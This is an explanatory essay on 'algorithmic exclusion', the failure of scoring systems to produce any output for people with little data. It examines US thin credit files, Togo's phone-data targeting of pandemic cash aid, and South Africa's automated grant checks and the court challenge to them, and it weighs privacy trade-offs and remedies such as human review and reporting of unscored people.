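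Clinics with paper charts cannot retrain a model, but they may be able to test one. If a clinic photographed the eyes of 100 people whom a specialist had diagnosed with a disease, and a model detected the disease in 90 of them, the clinic would know the model's detection rate to within about six percentage points. The clinic would also need to test the model on healthy patients to measure false alarms. The photographs cost little, but the test requires a specialist's time, and clinics want such a model largely because specialists are scarce.

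## People with too little data to be scored

Some AI systems can use data collected on the spot. A clinic with paper charts, for example, can photograph its patients and run a model on the pictures. Other systems need existing records, such as years of loan repayments, and return nothing for people who have none. *Algorithmic exclusion* is a system's failure to return any useful output about a person because it has too little data on them. Catherine Tucker, an economist at MIT, introduced the term in a working paper of the same name. She proposed changes to the law in *Artificial intelligence and algorithmic exclusion* (Tucker, 2025), published by the Hamilton Project, an economic policy program at the Brookings Institution.

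### No score and no recorded error

A system that judges individuals needs data to train its model and also data about each person it judges. Tucker is concerned with cases where the second kind is missing. A lender could train its model on a perfectly balanced sample and still know nothing about a particular applicant. She compares this to a car's GPS in a tunnel, which has an accurate map but can't locate the car.

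An auditor can detect a biased prediction by comparing the score with what the person later did, but can't do this for someone who was never scored. Suppose 500 people from each of two groups apply for a loan. The system can score 490 people in group A and 400 in group B, and it approves 60% of those it scores in each group. An audit of the scores will find equal approval rates, even though 59% of all applicants in group A got a loan and only 48% of those in group B did. Errors on a small group still count toward a test average if the group is scored, but the 110 unscored applicants add no errors to it.

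Statisticians often fill gaps in a person's record with estimates from similar people. They need some known facts to decide who is similar, and many excluded people have no record at all. Tucker's research suggests that many commercial systems, including some run by companies close to the credit bureaus, return no prediction instead of filling the gaps.

One of her examples, Tiberius, does not fit the definition. This American system for allocating Covid-19 vaccines used a census survey that undercounts renters and Black and Hispanic people. It still produced allocations, so the risk was that the allocations would be wrong, which an ordinary audit can detect.

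Tucker expects lower-income people to be excluded most often, because they deal less with the banks, formal employers and online services that create records. She also lists new immigrants, survivors of domestic violence who use aliases, and people who are rarely online. Companies combine records by matching a name or a phone number, so a survivor who changes both may appear to have no earlier records.

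Tucker proposes modest legal changes. A US Senate bill, the Eliminating Bias in Algorithmic Systems Act of 2023, would make federal agencies report on what they do about "bias, discrimination, and other harms" from algorithms. Tucker would add "exclusion" to that list and have audits identify who lacks the data a system needs. She would extend the risk assessments and human oversight in the European Union's AI Act to cover missing data and missing outputs. She would also require credit agencies to tell people which information the algorithm lacked. She does not recommend what should happen once an audit finds that people are missing.

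### Thin credit files in the United States

American lenders rely on credit scores, which companies calculate from records of past borrowing. A *thin file* is a credit record with only a few accounts or a few years of history. *How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) uses anonymized credit reports on 50 million people to examine how well VantageScore 3.0, a widely used score, predicts who will fall behind on payments.

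Blattner and Nelson compared mortgage applicants' credit scores with whether they defaulted over the next two years. Rejected applicants had no mortgage to default on (the selective labels problem again), so the study used credit cards, car loans and home-equity loans instead. More than 90% of applicants had at least one loan on file. The score's AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest.

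To test whether the gap came from the model or from the credit files, Blattner and Nelson built their own models from 219 items in the credit reports of about 365,000 applicants. They fitted a separate model for each group, and then reweighted the data so that each group counted equally. Neither change narrowed the gap much.

The contents of the files mattered far more. The AUC was 0.72 for applicants with one or two accounts and 0.85 for those with 10 to 14. Minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two accounts. Blattner and Nelson sorted the files into nine types by thickness, past defaults and whether they included a mortgage. Differences in the mix of types accounted for 46% of the gap for minority applicants and 53% for low-income ones.

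Sparse data therefore explains at most about half of the gap, because these percentages also include the effect of past defaults. The AUC was 0.72 for files with a serious default, no better than for files with one or two accounts, so a longer record does not always make a person easier to predict. The rest of the gap was concentrated among people with no defaults on file. Some of their missed payments may have gone unreported, or their incomes may have been less stable, making a first default harder to predict.

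An inaccurate score can cost a reliable borrower a loan even if it is right on average. In Blattner and Nelson's model, a lender who knows that a score is noisy gives it less weight and relies more on what is typical of similar applicants. With one score, this amounts to:

estimate = w × score + (1 − w) × average

The weight w is the variance in applicants' true creditworthiness divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the score's errors. Suppose w is 0.8 for most applicants. Blattner and Nelson estimate that the typical error is 2.2 times as large for minority applicants, which would reduce their w to about 0.45. If two applicants both score 20 points above average, the lender would estimate that the one with the higher w is 16 points above average and the other is 9 points above. A lender that requires 12 would approve only the first. If the cutoff were below average, the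 same noise would help some weak applicants by making them look closer to average.

Blattner and Nelson calculate that equally precise scores would shrink the gap in mortgage approvals by up to half. However, they studied mortgage applicants, nearly all of whom had some record, so the results concern imprecise scores more than missing ones. People with no file probably fare worse. A lender that refuses them also prevents them from building the record that the next lender will want.

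### Togo's payments by phone

In April 2020, Togo's government launched Novissi, a cash program for people who had lost work in the pandemic. The government had too little data on who was poor, because it had no register of poor households and its last census, from 2011, had not recorded wealth. At first it paid informal workers in and around the capital, whom it identified from the occupations on the voter roll.

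To reach poor people in the countryside, the government worked with researchers and the charity GiveDirectly. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) describes the method:

1. The researchers used wealth estimates from satellite images to find the 100 poorest of Togo's 397 cantons, its smallest administrative districts.
2. Interviewers phoned people who seemed to live there, and 8,915 completed a survey about their households and possessions. A formula converted their answers into an estimate of daily spending.
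3. Togo's two phone companies supplied records of calls, texts, mobile payments and the towers that handled each call. Software summarized each subscriber's records in roughly a thousand measures.
4. An algorithm learned which patterns of phone use went with poverty among the survey respondents, and then estimated the poverty of other subscribers.
5. People in the 100 cantons registered by phone. The program had enough money for the 29% with the lowest estimates and paid them through their phones.

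Aiken and colleagues used the survey to calculate what share of the poorest 29% each method would wrongly leave out.

| Who gets paid first | Share of the poorest 29% left out |
|---|---|
| Lowest estimates from phone records | 53% |
| Poorest occupations, mainly farming | 59% |
| Poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61% |
| Poorest cantons | 67% |
| People chosen at random | 70% |
| Informal workers, the original rule | 78% |

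The phone method was the best that Togo could have used, but it still missed more than half of the people it was meant to find. The true error rates are uncertain because the survey did not measure spending directly, and the formula used to estimate it explains only about 48% of the variation in what people spend. Togo had no time to give every household an up-to-date questionnaire, which in a simulated nationwide program would have left out 37% of the poorest, compared with 50% for phone records.

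The phone estimates also go out of date. If the model and phone records had been about 18 months old, the share of payments reaching the intended people would have fallen by 10% to 14%, removing most of the advantage over choosing recipients by district.

#### People without phones

People with no access to a phone could not receive the money. They were also missing from the test, since all 8,915 respondents had answered a phone. The 53% error rate therefore covers only phone users, and the rate among all poor people was higher. In a national survey from 2018 and 2019, 71% of rural men but only 33% of rural women owned a phone. Households that gave the interviewers no phone number spent $1.75 per person a day, compared with $2.56 for households that gave one.

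Phone ownership had probably risen by late 2020, and several people could register on one handset if each had a SIM card. But a new SIM card has no usage history, and about 27% of registrations came from cards with no outgoing calls or texts in the months the researchers had examined. The model could not score the people who registered with those cards.

Aiken and colleagues found that the method did not wrongly exclude women more often than men. J-PAL's *Using machine learning and mobile phone data*, a summary from a research network that studies poverty programs, repeats this result and adds that the payments would miss the roughly 15% of households without a phone. The comparison of men and women covers only households with an active phone number, so it leaves out the much larger gap in phone ownership.

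The algorithm was only one of several barriers. About 40% of eligible people tried to register, and 72% of those who tried eventually succeeded, so only about 29% of eligible people registered. The average registration took four attempts.

### South Africa's automated grant checks

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant began in May 2020 and now pays R370 a month, about $23, to adults under 60 with little or no income. In April 2022, the government moved all applications online and made automated checks decisive. The High Court judgment on the system, *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025), describes how it works:

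1. The applicant fills in an online form, which asks how much money they received in the past month, including gifts.
2. Software searches government databases, including those for tax, unemployment insurance and student aid, for signs of other income.
3. A second check adds up the deposits in the applicant's bank account. If they exceed R624 for the month, the agency refuses the grant.
4. If the two checks disagree, the agency follows the bank check.
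5. A refused applicant can appeal online but cannot submit new evidence.

These steps require no machine learning, but the system makes decisions about millions of people from whatever data is available. Approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million between March and April 2022. In Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), the legal scholar Mark Gaffley attributes the fall in recipients to the digital process. But the new rules also cut the income limit from R595 to R350, so the fall overstates the effect of automation. The government later raised the limit to R624 to settle a lawsuit.

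The judgment cites a research unit's 2021 estimate that the system wrongly rejected about 35% of eligible claimants, or 4.5 million of 13 million. Officials had told the researchers that the employment data were one to two years old, and many South Africans move in and out of work faster than that. The estimate did not come from checking individual refusals, and it predates the 2022 rules.

In most of these wrongful refusals, the system found data but misread it, for example by treating an old job as current or a deposit meant for a relative as the applicant's income. These cases are therefore not algorithmic exclusion. Having fewer records can make it easier to qualify, because an applicant who is paid in cash leaves no deposit for the bank check to find.

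People who never apply are closer to Tucker's definition. The government estimated that 18.3 million adults in the age group had incomes below the limit, but in March 2023 only 14 million applied and 8.3 million were successful. If the estimate is right, at least 4.3 million people with low enough incomes did not apply. Some of them will have had another grant, and others no smartphone or internet connection. The system's error rate does not count people who never applied.

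#### The court case

The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign #PayTheGrants challenged the rules. On January 23, 2025, Judge Leonard Twala of the High Court in Pretoria declared the online-only rule, the database checks and the bank check unconstitutional. He also struck down the ban on new evidence and ruled that only regular money, such as wages, counts as income. He told the government to plan increases in the grant and the income limit but did not set the amounts.

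The National Treasury had argued that such a large program needs safeguards against fraud, and that no other method could verify incomes as reliably as the bank check. Twala agreed that safeguards were necessary but found that these kept out eligible people, and that the government was using them to save money.

The ruling is suspended while the government appeals, so the state can keep digitizing its grants (Daily Maverick, 2026). The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on August 25, 2026. The government warned that complying with the order could cost up to R139 billion a year, according to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*. The judges asked whether the government's kiosks and other help were enough for people without phones or digital skills. The rights of at least 16 million people are at stake, according to the Institute for Economic Justice's *SRD appeal hearing set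 for 25 August* (2026).

By November 25, the court had still not ruled. Damons (2026) reports in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* that the government is waiting for the ruling before settling its wider policy on income support.

### Should someone collect the missing data?

Tucker's account suggests collecting data on the people who are missing as an obvious remedy. The argument for doing so assumes that lenders and governments will use these systems anyway and that having no record counts against a person. It also assumes that new records would be accurate enough to change decisions, usually for the better, and that nobody would use them for more harmful purposes.

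The argument against collecting more data on people with few records is that they can reasonably prefer to go without a loan or a payment rather than have their data collected, especially if there is some other way to get help. A record outlasts its original purpose, and an agency that wants to find people can search data that another agency gathered to help them. Those with the fewest records may also be the people with the most to fear from such a search.

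Tucker acknowledges this danger and gives two examples. US immigration authorities use a case-management system from Palantir that gathers exhaustive data on people who may be undocumented or connected to someone who is. In 2025, DOGE, the government's cost-cutting team, was using federal housing data to find households in public housing with an undocumented member, so that it could remove the whole household, including US citizens. These families had given their details to get a home, so the example is strong evidence that records can be used against the people they were meant to serve. It also concerns some of the new immigrants whom Tucker wants systems to recognize.

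A domestic violence survivor who uses an alias faces a similar choice. Linking the alias to her legal name would restore her credit history, but it would also create a record that could help her abuser find her.

#### What more data would do in each case

Having no credit record clearly hurts people, and Blattner and Nelson's results suggest that better information would help many good borrowers. It is less clear that easily available records would provide it. When they added payday-loan records to their models, the gap in accuracy did not shrink. Rent records are more promising, because most tenants pay rent every month and credit files usually leave it out. Black households occupy 19% of rented homes in the United States but only 8% of owner-occupied ones, so counting mortgages and ignoring rent puts them at a disadvantage. But Tucker says that nobody knows how much rent records would improve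 the scores or reduce racial disparities, and that making landlords report them could raise rents.

Rent records would also include missed payments. Landlords, insurers and employers use credit scores too, so a tenant who fell behind during an illness could be turned down for an apartment or job as well as a loan. Letting tenants choose whether to report, which some can already do for $5 a month, avoids some of this harm. But if most reliable tenants sign up, lenders may begin to treat a missing rent record as a bad sign, and declining to report will no longer protect tenants.

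Togo offers the strongest case for using personal data, because people urgently needed money and the phone companies already held the records. The table gives a rough estimate of the effect of not using those records. Paying the poorest prefectures first would have missed 61% of the poorest phone users, instead of 53%. A government could reasonably decide that this difference justifies using the records in an emergency, but it might decide otherwise for a permanent program, since the records show where people go and whom they call. Aiken and colleagues replaced phone numbers with codes and kept the data on secure university servers, but they warn that others can often identify some of the people in such data. They obtained survey respondents' consent before matching their answers to phone records, but the model estimated the wealth of every subscriber on the network, not just the respondents.

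More phone data would not have helped people without phones. Giving them phones would have helped, but it would also have made them as easy to track as everyone else.

South Africa's case gives the least support for collecting more data. The state already had several databases on its applicants, and using them led it to refuse people who qualified. Supporters of measurement can fairly reply that the data were out of date and that accurate records would have prevented many of the errors. Twala held that the government, not the applicants, was responsible for keeping the databases current. But even accurate records would not show whether a deposit was a wage or money for a cousin's school fees, and a system that could tell the difference would need to know much more about people's families.

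#### The limits of an exemption

Tucker would limit her proposal to predictions that benefit the person, and would exempt people who have chosen to leave no data. Both limits are sensible in principle but hard to apply. The housing records helped tenants until the government found another use for them, so nobody could have reliably classified them as beneficial or harmful at the start. A missing file also doesn't show whether a person avoids credit cards or couldn't get one from any bank, and asking them would create a record.

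The argument that being unrecorded protects people does not always hold either. Benefit-fraud models mostly ignore people who have never claimed benefits, but someone who cannot prove their income or address may be unable to claim any. The argument is most convincing when people can get help by other means.

### Remedies that need no new files

#### Human review

A lender or welfare office could send every case it cannot score to an employee. The applicant could show rent receipts or a letter from an employer, and the employee could record the decision without keeping the documents. Twala's order would do something similar in South Africa by letting people apply at the agency's offices and bring new evidence to an appeal. Review achieves little unless applicants can add evidence, because an official who sees only the data that led to the refusal will usually reach the same answer.

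In Togo, about 27% of the roughly 176,500 successful registrations would have been about 48,000 people. At ten minutes per phone review, 50 people could have finished the reviews in a month. South Africa would need a much larger staff because it has millions of refusals. Reviewers can also be biased or overworked, so an agency would need to check their decisions as carefully as the software's.

#### Payments without a means test

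A government that pays everyone does not need to know who is poor. Aiken and colleagues compared universal payments with the phone method, using Novissi's rural budget of about $4 million. Dividing the money equally among the 154,238 registrants in their calculation would have given each $26, while paying only 29% of them would have given each recipient about $89. They concluded that every targeting method they tried could do more good than universal payments if planners chose the right number of recipients.

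That conclusion depends on how much more a dollar is worth to a poorer person. In their formula, a small payment to someone living on $1 a day counts eight times as much as the same payment to someone living on $2. The conclusion also depends on a fixed budget and leaves out people who never registered. Universal payments sent by phone would also miss people without phones, so the government would need to hand out some of the money in person.

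In South Africa, paying R370 a month to all 18.3 million people below the income limit would cost about R81 billion a year, compared with a grant budget of R33.6 billion in 2024/25. Without a means test, better-off adults would also receive the grant, which would raise the total unless the government recovered their share through taxes. Universal payments also require some proof of identity so that nobody collects twice. Checking identity is far less intrusive than checking a month of bank deposits, but it would still exclude people without papers.

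As a compromise, a cash aid program can pay everyone in a poor district without records of anyone's income. Lenders have no equivalent, because a lender that approved every applicant would soon run out of money.

#### A duty to report missing results

Both sides could accept a rule requiring companies and agencies to publish how many people got no result. Tucker points out that software can easily detect a missing input and that her proposal would not require firms to collect new types of data. In the loan example, the report would show the disparity between 10 unscored people in group A and 100 in group B. Firms would need to know applicants' race or income to break down the count by those characteristics, but even the total of 110 would give a regulator reason to investigate.

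A firm could reduce its total of unscored people by giving everyone without a file an average score. Tucker answers that a poor prediction at least gives auditors something to examine. That is true only if auditors can tell a filled-in score from a real one, so the rule should require firms to report filled-in scores separately, along with how accurate they turned out to be.

No firm or agency can count people who never approached it. A government can estimate their number, without keeping a permanent file on any of them, by anonymously surveying randomly chosen households, including those without phones. Togo's national survey of 6,171 households, for example, was enough to show that two-thirds of rural women had no phone of their own.
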